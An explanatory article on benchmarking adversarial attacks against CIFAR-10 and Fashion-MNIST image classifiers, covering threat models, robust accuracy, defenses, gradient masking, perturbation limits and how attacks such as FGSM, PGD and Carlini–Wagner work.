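# Benchmarking adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST: how to choose the attacks, and why results from different defense papers do not compare

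## What an attack benchmark measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack changes the picture slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. A benchmark runs a fixed set of such attacks against several classifiers under the same conditions and records how many test pictures each classifier still labels correctly. Benchmarks often use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, also in ten classes.

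NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known adversarial attacks to 1988 and mentions work from 2004 on linear spam filters. In 2013, the groups of Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found adversarial examples by gradient optimization, the method most attacks still use. A large number of defenses followed. Many had been tested only against weak attacks before publication, and stronger attacks later broke them, which is why measuring robustness needs so much care.

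### The classifier and its gradient

The classifier receives a picture x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, which makes 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns them into one score per class, the logits z₁, …, z₁₀, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. It is close to zero when p_y is close to 1, and it grows as p_y falls.

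Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input image. For a CIFAR-10 image, that gradient has 3,072 entries, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if one pixel value increased. Changing every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss is often enough to make the network misclassify the image.

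### The threat model

Before running any attack, evaluators must write down how much the attacker may change the image and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this the threat model and divides it into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The paper argues that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits can replace the whole image.

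An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so it is harder to show that a defense resists untargeted ones, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

A benchmark usually defines the attacker's capabilities as a limit ε on the size of the perturbation, measured by a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the picture. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Common limits on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2, and a perturbation can meet either limit while exceeding the other. Shifting all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 meets the L-infinity limit but gives an L2 distance of about 1.74.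 Changing one number by 0.5 meets the L2 limit but is about 16 times the L-infinity limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as well-defined and think it almost certain that a model that fails under them will also fail under more realistic conditions.

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) distinguish three things such an attacker may have instead: queries that return the probability of every class, queries that return only the final label, and some or all of the training data. With training data, an attacker can build a surrogate model, a classifier that imitates the target, and use it to make adversarial examples that may also fool the target. NIST uses "black-box"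 more narrowly, for attackers with little beyond query access, and classifies many who have suitable data as "gray-box".

### Robust accuracy, and why attacks only bound it

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy demands more of each picture. For n test pictures xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and a classifier f, it is

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of pictures i for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every allowed x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

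The unaltered picture is one of the allowed versions, so a picture that the classifier gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can test a model on every permitted version of a picture. With ordinary 8-bit colour and a limit of 8/255, each number in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values, which makes roughly 10^3,780 permitted versions of one photograph. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard, notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method avoids an explosion of work as the problem grows.

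An attack therefore searches only a tiny part of the permitted set. If it finds a version of a picture that the classifier mislabels, that one counterexample proves the classifier is not robust on that picture. If it finds none, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it, and the benchmark counts the picture as robust in both cases. The measured figure is thus an upper bound on robust accuracy, as long as the attack respected the limit.

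Take 1,000 test pictures, of which a classifier labels 900 correctly when nobody interferes. A weak attack breaks 300 of the 900, leaving 600, and the measured robust accuracy is 60%. A stronger attack breaks 500, leaving 400, and the figure is 40%. The classifier has not changed. Its true robust accuracy is at most 40%, and could be 10% if a still better search exists. (Some papers give the attack's success rate instead, often counting only the 900: 33% and 56% here. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse.)

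Unlike ordinary sampling error, this error does not shrink with more test pictures. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of expected loss, whereas loss under a particular attack always errs in the model's favour. They call the gap between the true worst case and what a given attack finds the model's "obscurity" to that attack. The gap can be large, and they reduced one CIFAR-10 defense's accuracy under attack from 75% to under 10%.

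### One table, two questions

A benchmark's results form a table of models by attacks. With invented figures for two models:

| | Weak attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 55% | 50% |

Each row compares different attacks on one model, while a column compares defenses under the same attack. Within a row, a lower figure means a stronger attack. In practice, a column should cover a whole suite of attacks and count an image as a survivor only if it withstands all of them. Here A does better under the weak attack and B under the stronger one. Comparing A's 60% with B's 50% ranks neither the attacks nor the defenses, because both the model and the attack differ. Readers make this kind of comparison when they take one figure from each of two defense papers.

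Carlini and colleagues stress that no attack is strongest on every model, so a ranking of attacks on A may not hold on B. Ranking the models within a column also has a limit, because it compares two upper bounds on robust accuracy. If the suite comes close to the true value on A but misses many adversarial examples on B, then B leads only because the attacks searched it less successfully. How likely this is depends a good deal on how the defense works.

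### The main kinds of defense

Adversarial training is the most studied kind of defense. At each step the trainer attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the attacked pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, in which the trainer chooses the weights θ that minimize the average, over the training pictures, of the maximum of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all permitted changes δ. The attack only approximates the inner maximum. Adversarial training takes much longer than ordinary training and lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) matched 96 of 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture, and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was about 7.6 percentage points lower on average. The most robust of the 98 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28%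 robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks.

An input transformation defense puts a filter g in front of a mostly unchanged classifier f, so the system computes f(g(x)). The filter might compress or denoise the image to try to remove the attacker's changes while keeping the content intact. If g is differentiable, the attacker can usually take gradients through the filter and classifier together. If it is not, Athalye and colleagues run the filter normally on the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation, often the identity function, on the backward pass.

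Randomization makes a defense's computation differ from run to run, for instance by drawing a new transformation for every picture. Barrage of Random Transforms, one of the nine defenses in Mahmood and colleagues' study, is a randomized defense. A gradient from a single draw may mislead the attacker, who has to average over many draws. A randomized defense can also classify the same picture correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so the definition of robust accuracy above has to be modified.

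Detection adds a component that rejects suspicious inputs, so the attacker must both evade the detector and obtain a wrong label. A detector could stop every attack by rejecting every input, so the evaluation must also show how many clean images it rejects. NIST considers detecting adversarial inputs no easier than building a robust classifier, and cites work in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detectors.

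Ensembles combine several networks, so the attacker has to fool enough of them at once. But adversarial examples made on one network often fool another, even one with a different architecture and training set, so the members need to make different mistakes. Defenses can also mix these ideas. Buffer Zones, also among Mahmood and colleagues' nine defenses, uses several models, fixed transformations and detection together.

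### Gradient masking

Many of these designs can make an attack fail without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. The model's gradients become useless to the attacker, but the permitted set still contains pictures that the model mislabels. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defense's design can cause it. A non-differentiable step or numerical instability leaves the gradient missing or wrong, randomness makes it noisy, and a long chain of repeated computation makes it vanish or explode.

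A particularly clean case needs no defense at all. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

(−1 + p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i.

Multiplying all logits by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, because the highest logit stays the highest. But if the correct class led by 2, it now leads by 200, and the runner-up's probability is around 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computer rounds p_y to 1 and the other probabilities to 0, so every term in the gradient becomes 0. Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 model. Until they divided the logits by a constant, nearly all gradient entries were zero and a standard gradient attack achieved little.

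Gradient masking can also reverse the expected order of attacks. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so should do at least as well. But Mahmood and colleagues explain that a black-box attack may succeed against masked gradients where a white-box attack fails, because it does not use the model's gradients directly. Athalye and colleagues list this reversal as one of five warning signs of masking, but the absence of these signs does not prove that a model's gradients are unmasked. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to treating the list as a conclusive test. RobustBench simply excludes models with zero gradients, random behaviour or an optimization loop at prediction time. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard, but prefer it to publishing figures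 they cannot trust.

### Certified methods

A certified method tries to prove that no permitted change to a picture can alter its label, instead of searching for a change that does. Interval bound propagation starts from the range that each input number may take, xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and computes layer by layer a range that must contain every value the network could produce. The proof succeeds if the lower bound on the correct class's logit exceeds the upper bound on every other class's logit. Randomized smoothing outputs the most likely label under random noise and yields guarantees for the L2 norm. The share of pictures with a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so a weak verifier can underestimate robust accuracy but, unlike a weak attack, cannot overestimate it.

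Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both for a CIFAR-10 network trained for certification at 8/255. The network was proved robust on 35.84% of the test images and classified 36.69% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between two figures less than one percentage point apart.

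That network's clean accuracy was low, at 53.69%. Its teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, reached 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify it on any of the first ten pictures within the limit of 1,000 seconds. The teacher is probably the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove it. Proof generally requires a network built or trained for the purpose. The ranges widen at each layer, so on other networks the lower bound is often far below the true value. As Carlini and colleagues point out, even a successful proof covers only the pictures it examined. RobustBench reports only upper bounds, on the grounds that they are usually much closer to the true value.

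## Choosing the dataset and the perturbation limit

A robust accuracy figure applies only to one dataset and one perturbation limit, so evaluators have to fix both before they run an attack. Most evaluators follow a convention for the limit on CIFAR-10, but Fashion-MNIST has none, and the choice of limit there can make the robust accuracies of the same two networks almost equal or differ by sixty percentage points.

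### The two datasets

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and Fashion-MNIST has 60,000. Each also has 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels in colour, and their classes are airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Fashion-MNIST images are 28 × 28 pixels in greyscale, and their classes are t-shirt, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. An attacker can change 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image but only 784 in a Fashion-MNIST image.

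Attacking small pictures takes less compute, which matters because a benchmark repeats every attack on every picture for every model. A picture from ImageNet, the standard collection of larger photographs, usually has 224 × 224 pixels, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) attacks ordinarily trained networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set, but one of its checks on ImageNet covers 700 pictures. Compute can still be a limit on CIFAR-10, where the paper runs AutoAttack on only 1,000 pictures.

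Mahmood and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because seven of their nine defenses were already configured for it. This is a good reason, because anyone who moves a defense to a new dataset has to retune it, and a poor result may then reflect the retuning more than the defense. They also wanted a dataset hard enough to show how much a defense lowers clean accuracy.

The benchmark includes Fashion-MNIST because the older MNIST collection of handwritten digits is too easy. Networks already reach 99.7% clean accuracy on MNIST, so many defenses might do well there. Fashion-MNIST also differs from CIFAR-10 in having no colour and quite different subjects, and many of the nine defenses had not been tested on it before. Using a second dataset therefore tests whether a defense carries over to different images, and some of the nine rank differently on the two datasets.

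Results on either dataset are a poor guide to performance on larger images. Wu, Song and colleagues point out in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* that convolutional networks called WideResNets held most of the top places on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, while transformers led on ImageNet. Someone who used the CIFAR-10 results to choose an architecture for large photographs would have chosen the wrong family.

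The limits don't carry over from one dataset to another either. RobustBench uses 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but 4/255 on ImageNet. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which people tried to spot the altered images among 224 × 224 bird photographs. The example they saw of a "highly perturbed" picture had a limit of 8/255, which is the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

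### The conventional limits on CIFAR-10

A digital picture typically stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight. RobustBench lists models from 2018 onwards at this limit. Its maintainers started with the L-infinity and L2 norms because researchers had studied these most. This explains why the convention has lasted, but it doesn't show that 8/255 is the right limit.

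The usual justification is that such a small change cannot alter what a person sees in the picture. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) calls this a fundamental assumption of the field and disputes it, reporting that successful attacks within 8/255 "not infrequently" also changed what people saw. A larger human test, described below, supports that objection.

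If an attacker spreads the L2 limit of 0.5 evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, each of the 3,072 numbers changes by 0.5/√3,072, about 0.009, or 2.3 levels out of 255. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, the same limit allows an even change of only a third of a level per number, so an L2 limit means little without the picture size.

Models usually score higher at L2 0.5 than at L-infinity 8/255. Bunzel found a mean accuracy under AutoAttack of 76.36% for the 20 models on the L2 leaderboard and 53.44% for the 98 on the L-infinity one. The leaderboards list different models, so this comparison is rough, but Wu and colleagues trained the same architecture for each limit and got 86.06% for L2 and about 75% for L-infinity. If a paper reports "robust accuracy on CIFAR-10" without naming the norm, the figure is hard to interpret, because the choice of norm can change it by more than ten points.

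### The pixel scale

The limit also depends on the scale of the pixel values, which is easy to get wrong in code. Many training programs don't feed a network values between 0 and 1. They first subtract the dataset's mean m and divide by its standard deviation s:

x_norm = (x − m) / s.

A change of δ in the original picture becomes δ/s on the new scale, and a change of δ on the new scale is only s × δ in the original. For CIFAR-10, s is about 0.247. Suppose an evaluator sets ε = 0.031, meaning roughly 8/255, but the attack code works on the normalized values. The largest real change is then

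0.031 × 0.247 ≈ 0.0077 ≈ 2/255.

If pixels have been normalized by dividing by a standard deviation of 0.247, an attack limit of 0.031 (8/255) gives the attacker only about a quarter of the intended limit, and nothing in the output looks unusual. The correct setting on the normalized scale is (8/255)/0.247, or about 0.127. Some programs instead rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1, where 0.031 amounts to about 4/255 on the original 0-to-1 scale.

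Changing the perturbation limit can change the result greatly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for one training method at several limits, with accuracy of 76.14% at 2/255 and 42.43% at 8/255. These results come from separately trained networks, so the gap will differ for a single network tested with a badly scaled attack. It will still be in the same direction, because the larger limit permits every change that the smaller one does.

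Attacks can also exceed the limit. The *Note on Implementation Errors* examines a defense that combines predictions from several resolutions of the same picture. It reports that published attacks that reduced this defense's accuracy to nearly zero used changes substantially larger than the intended limit. In the note's preliminary results for attacks within the limit, accuracy on CIFAR-100 (a related dataset with a hundred classes) stayed above 20%, which is low but not close to zero.

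The evaluator can catch both mistakes by converting the attacked images back to values between 0 and 1, subtracting the originals and printing the largest absolute difference. This difference should never exceed ε, and over a whole test set a working L-infinity attack will normally reach it. The attacked values must also stay between 0 and 1, the valid pixel range. The safest design puts the normalization inside the model, so that every attack receives ordinary pixel values.

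Rounding causes a smaller discrepancy. Papers write 0.03, 0.031 and 8/255 as though they were the same limit:

| Setting | Levels out of 255 | Largest whole-level change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.65 | 7 |
| 0.031 | 7.905 | 7 |
| 8/255 (0.03137…) | 8 | 8 |

The last column matters only if the attacker must save the result as an ordinary image file, which stores only whole levels. Most benchmarks allow fractional levels, so rounding the limit has only a slight effect. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 33.30% at 12/255 for one standard form of adversarial training, a drop of about 3.4 points per level. At roughly that rate, using 0.031 instead of 8/255 raises the measured accuracy by about 0.3 points, and using 0.03 raises it by about 1.2.

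A difference of even 0.3 points can change a ranking. RobustBench notes that seven of its CIFAR-10 entries use a limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255. Four of them are among the models ranked 63rd to 69th, which are all within 0.73 points of one another, so the order of the models in that range isn't very meaningful.

### Choosing a limit for Fashion-MNIST

RobustBench has no leaderboard for Fashion-MNIST, so each paper sets its own limit. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses L-infinity limits of 0.1 and 0.2 without explaining why. These limits equal 25.5 and 51 levels out of 255, roughly three and six times the CIFAR-10 convention. A coat on a plain background may well stay recognizable under a larger change than a small photograph of a frog would, but this needs to be checked by looking at the attacked images.

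Durgule trained a small network with two convolutional layers and about 50,000 weights in three ways, on clean pictures only, with adversarial training at 0.1, and with adversarial training at 0.2. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then brings the picture back within the limit. It ran three times on each of the 10,000 test pictures, each time taking 20 steps of size 0.25ε from a random starting point. A picture counted as robust only if the network still classified it correctly after each of the three runs. The pixel values stayed between 0 and 1 throughout, which rules out the scaling error above.

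| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

At a limit of 0.1, the two adversarially trained networks are 2.3 points apart, so they look about equally robust. At 0.2 they are almost 60 points apart. The network trained at 0.1 performs badly at 0.2, but the network trained at 0.2 does slightly better at 0.1 than the network trained at that limit. The table therefore supports Durgule's conclusion that robustness does not transfer between limits only when moving from 0.1 to 0.2.

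The paper's main argument also mixes perturbation limits, comparing losses recorded at 0.1 with accuracies measured at 0.2. Durgule found that the attack ended at nearly the same loss for both adversarially trained networks (0.388 and 0.440), although their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. He takes this as evidence that loss is a poor indicator of robustness. But at 0.1 the accuracies are also close, so similar losses are to be expected.

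The figures also come from one very small network and a single author, who did not run AutoAttack, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs. These weaknesses can't explain the 60-point gap, but the 2.3-point gap might disappear with a stronger attack or a second training run.

The table gives only three points on the curve of accuracy against ε, at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A benchmark should fill in the curve by attacking every model at a series of limits, say 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3, and plotting the robust accuracy at each. Each curve starts at the clean accuracy and should never rise. If it does, the attack at the larger limit has missed adversarial examples that the attack at the smaller limit found.

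At the far end of the curve, where ε = 0.5, the true robust accuracy of a classifier without randomness cannot exceed 10%. The attacker can move every pixel value to exactly 0.5, which turns any picture into the same grey square. The classifier gives that square a single label, which is right for at most one of the ten classes. People will have trouble telling a shirt from a coat at a much smaller ε.

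A useful limit lies between these ends. The undefended network should fail there, or the limit is not much of a test. People should still be able to name the garment, which the evaluator can check by showing them a few hundred attacked pictures. The defended models' accuracies should be neither all near their clean values nor all near zero. In Durgule's experiment, the undefended network got none of the 10,000 pictures right at 0.1, so smaller limits are worth testing too.

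The evaluator should name the main perturbation limit before testing the defenses being compared, because their accuracy curves can cross, and anyone who has seen the curves can pick a limit that favours one defense. In *Catastrophic Overfitting*, for example, adversarial training with a one-step attack has a robust accuracy of 74.72% at 2/255, against 73.14% for a variant that adds random noise first. At 12/255, the method without noise scores 0.00%, despite a clean accuracy of 80.23%, while the noisy variant scores 30.17%. Results at 2/255 alone would therefore lead a reader who cares about 12/255 to choose the wrong method. Each robust accuracy comes from a separate network, so the results compare training methods rather than two fixed models.

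### The best figure on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, up from the previous best of 71.07%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. They used a very large WideResNet and added 300 million generated images to the training data.

One network has since passed 73.71% on AutoAttack, with a score of 75.28%, and Bunzel names it as the most robust. It is the same WideResNet with an added operation, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside the network. But a gradient attack that approximates this operation on the backward pass lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks networks by their lowest known accuracy, so in April 2026 it still placed this one second, behind the network with 73.71%. On that evidence, MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack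 score without making the network more robust.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger claim to the record. In 2025 they reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack (74.94% in their detailed table) for a vision transformer, a network that splits the picture into patches and relates them to each other. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and the model was not on the leaderboard in April 2026, but it uses a standard architecture and ordinary adversarial training. RobustBench lists eleven CIFAR-10 networks for which the original evaluation added a further attack to AutoAttack, and that attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points. The record has therefore probably moved to about 75%, though this still needs independent confirmation.

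### A ceiling below 100%

Progress of a few points in two years raises the question of how far the figure can go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. (In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures.) A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither changes E. With synthetic pictures of perfect quality, E corresponds to a maximum accuracy of around 90%.

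Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would require about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time. Their best model used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate assumes that the formula holds across about nine more orders of magnitude. They fitted the formula only to WideResNets and say that other architectures need testing. The transformer result supports that caveat, since Wu and colleagues got further with fewer and lower-quality synthetic pictures.

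Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether the networks or the test caused the ceiling on accuracy. They collected the 2,629 test pictures that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack and showed the attacked versions to three members of their own team and to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. Each picked a class and stated high or low confidence. The three people later classified the unaltered versions too. They did 25% worse on average on the attacked pictures and got about 64% of them right. GPT-4 got 44% of the attacked pictures right.

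A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four answers were correct, or if one person was correct with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had in effect drawn a different animal or vehicle. The others no longer showed a clear object. If people classified the remaining 7,371 test pictures perfectly, their average accuracy over the whole set would be 90.46%.

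The close agreement between 90.46% and the formula's ceiling may be partly luck, because one figure is a very long extrapolation and the other depends on three colleagues who knew what the study was about. The 727 pictures are stronger evidence, and they are enough to undermine the assumption that a change within 8/255 always leaves the label unchanged.

This affects comparisons most at the top of the leaderboard. The 727 pictures make up 7.27% of the test set, while the gap between first and tenth place is 6.4 points. Invalid pictures would not change the ranking if every model were tested on the same ones, but AutoAttack makes new pictures for each model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. A better model may therefore be tested on more invalid pictures, so the leaderboard could understate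 its lead. A gap of a point or two near the top could come mainly from differences in how many of each model's attacked pictures still show the labelled object.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid pictures. On the 9,273 that remain, their model scores 79.49%. But they looked for invalid pictures only among those their own model had misclassified, so the removal could only raise its score. Another model may have classified some of the 727 removed pictures correctly, and those correct answers would no longer count. A fair correction would require people to judge the attacked pictures of every model in the benchmark, which is a great deal of work. Until someone does that, the uncorrected score on the full test set is the only figure that different models have in common.

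## How the gradient-based attacks work and how to set them

After setting the dataset and the perturbation limit ε, an evaluator chooses which attacks to run and with what settings. Some gradient-based attacks look for the highest loss within ε. Others look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and the evaluator then compares the size of that change with ε.

### One signed step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss J once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

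x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

The sign function replaces each gradient entry with its sign, +1 or −1. An L-infinity limit applies to each pixel value separately, so an attacker can change every value by the full amount, even in pixels that matter little, without reducing how much the others can change.

A linear classifier with two classes shows why this works so well. It computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the margin is the amount by which that sum favours the correct class. FGSM shifts each value by ε against its weight, so the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights averaging 0.01 in size and a limit of 8/255, that is

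(8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

Every picture with a margin below 0.96 now gets the wrong label. Random changes of plus or minus 8/255 would mostly cancel out, and if all the weights have size 0.01, such changes typically move the margin by only about 0.017, or 1/55 as much. The shift from the attack also grows with the number of pixel values. On a Fashion-MNIST picture, which has 784, it would be only 0.25 with weights of the same size.

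For a linear classifier FGSM is exact, meaning that no other permitted change lowers the margin further. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at a limit of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, and reported an error of 87.15% for a CIFAR-10 network at a limit of 0.1. (They measured that limit on preprocessed pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it can't be compared directly with 8/255.)

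Later measurements count against the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. Durgule measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients during an attack on Fashion-MNIST networks at a limit of 0.1. For a linear function it would always be 1. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the network trained at 0.2. FGSM follows the direction computed at the start for the whole permitted distance, but on the second network that direction was nearly useless after a quarter of it.

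### Repeated steps: BIM, MIM and PGD

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), does this:

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t, y))).

α is the step size, and clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value and inside the valid pixel range. The original version of the attack moved each value by one level out of 255 per step and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, with ε in levels. For ε = 8, this gives 10 steps, which is enough to reach the edge of the permitted set but leaves few for changing direction.

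The momentum iterative method (MIM) steps along a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest one. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, define it as

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇J(x_t, y) / ‖∇J(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1}),

where μ sets how slowly old gradients fade and the L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. With μ = 0, MIM becomes BIM. Momentum mainly helps when the attacker makes examples on one network to fool another. On ImageNet, BIM and MIM both fooled the Inception v3 network on 100% of the pictures when they had its gradients. When Dong and colleagues gave those pictures to a different network, Inception v4, BIM's success rate was 22.8% and MIM's was 48.8%. For a white-box test, then, MIM offers little that BIM doesn't.

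Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, starts from a random point within the limit:

x₀ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly from −ε to ε

x_{t+1} = P(x_t + α · sign(∇J(x_t, y))).

P is the projection, which moves a point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists projection as a difference between PGD and BIM, which uses clipping. Under an L-infinity limit, projection and clipping are the same operation. Under an L2 limit, PGD steps along the gradient divided by its L2 norm, and the projection scales down the whole change until it is within the limit.

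| Attack | Starting point | Steps | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Original picture | One, of size ε | Sign of the gradient |
| BIM | Original picture | Many | Sign of the latest gradient |
| MIM | Original picture | Many | Sign of a running sum of gradients |
| PGD | Random point within ε | Many | Sign of the latest gradient |

FGSM, BIM, MIM and PGD are so closely related that one program can run them all, and a paper that lists all four has tested one idea at four settings. The library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), for example, implements BIM as PGD without the random start. Momentum, another of the differences, seems to matter little. Croce and Hein attacked 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with and without a form of momentum, using cross-entropy and a step size of ε/4, and momentum changed the measured robust accuracy by more than half a point on only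 one model. Two attacks that measure the same robust accuracy can still succeed on different images, but when all four attacks maximize cross-entropy, they all fail if its gradient vanishes.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

DeepFool, from 2016, estimates how far away the nearest wrong label is. For a linear classifier the distance is exact: the margin divided by the L2 norm of the weights for an L2 limit, or by the sum of their absolute values for an L-infinity limit. In the example above, a picture with a margin of 0.5 lies 0.5/30.72 ≈ 0.016 from the boundary in L-infinity, or about 4 levels out of 255. For a network, DeepFool treats each logit as linear near the current point and computes, for every wrong class k, the L2 distance

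d_k = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₂.

It steps to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, recomputes the gradients, and repeats until the label changes. It then stops without checking whether a smaller change would have been enough.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, published in 2017, treats the size of the change and the wrong label as one minimization problem. In its L2 form, it looks for the change δ that minimizes

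‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y − max z_i, −κ), with the inner maximum over the wrong classes i.

The second term falls as the highest wrong-class score rises relative to the correct class's score, and κ sets how far the wrong score must exceed the correct one before the term stops falling. If the constant c is too small, the attack barely changes the picture and fails, and if c is too large, it changes the picture more than necessary. The attack therefore runs many times with different values of c, which makes it slow. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) found that most implementations default to 10,000 steps.

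EAD, the elastic-net attack of 2018, adds the term β‖δ‖₁ to Carlini and Wagner's objective. This L1 penalty tends to concentrate the changes in a few pixels. With β = 0 the two objectives are identical, so the attacks are closely related, as BIM and PGD are.

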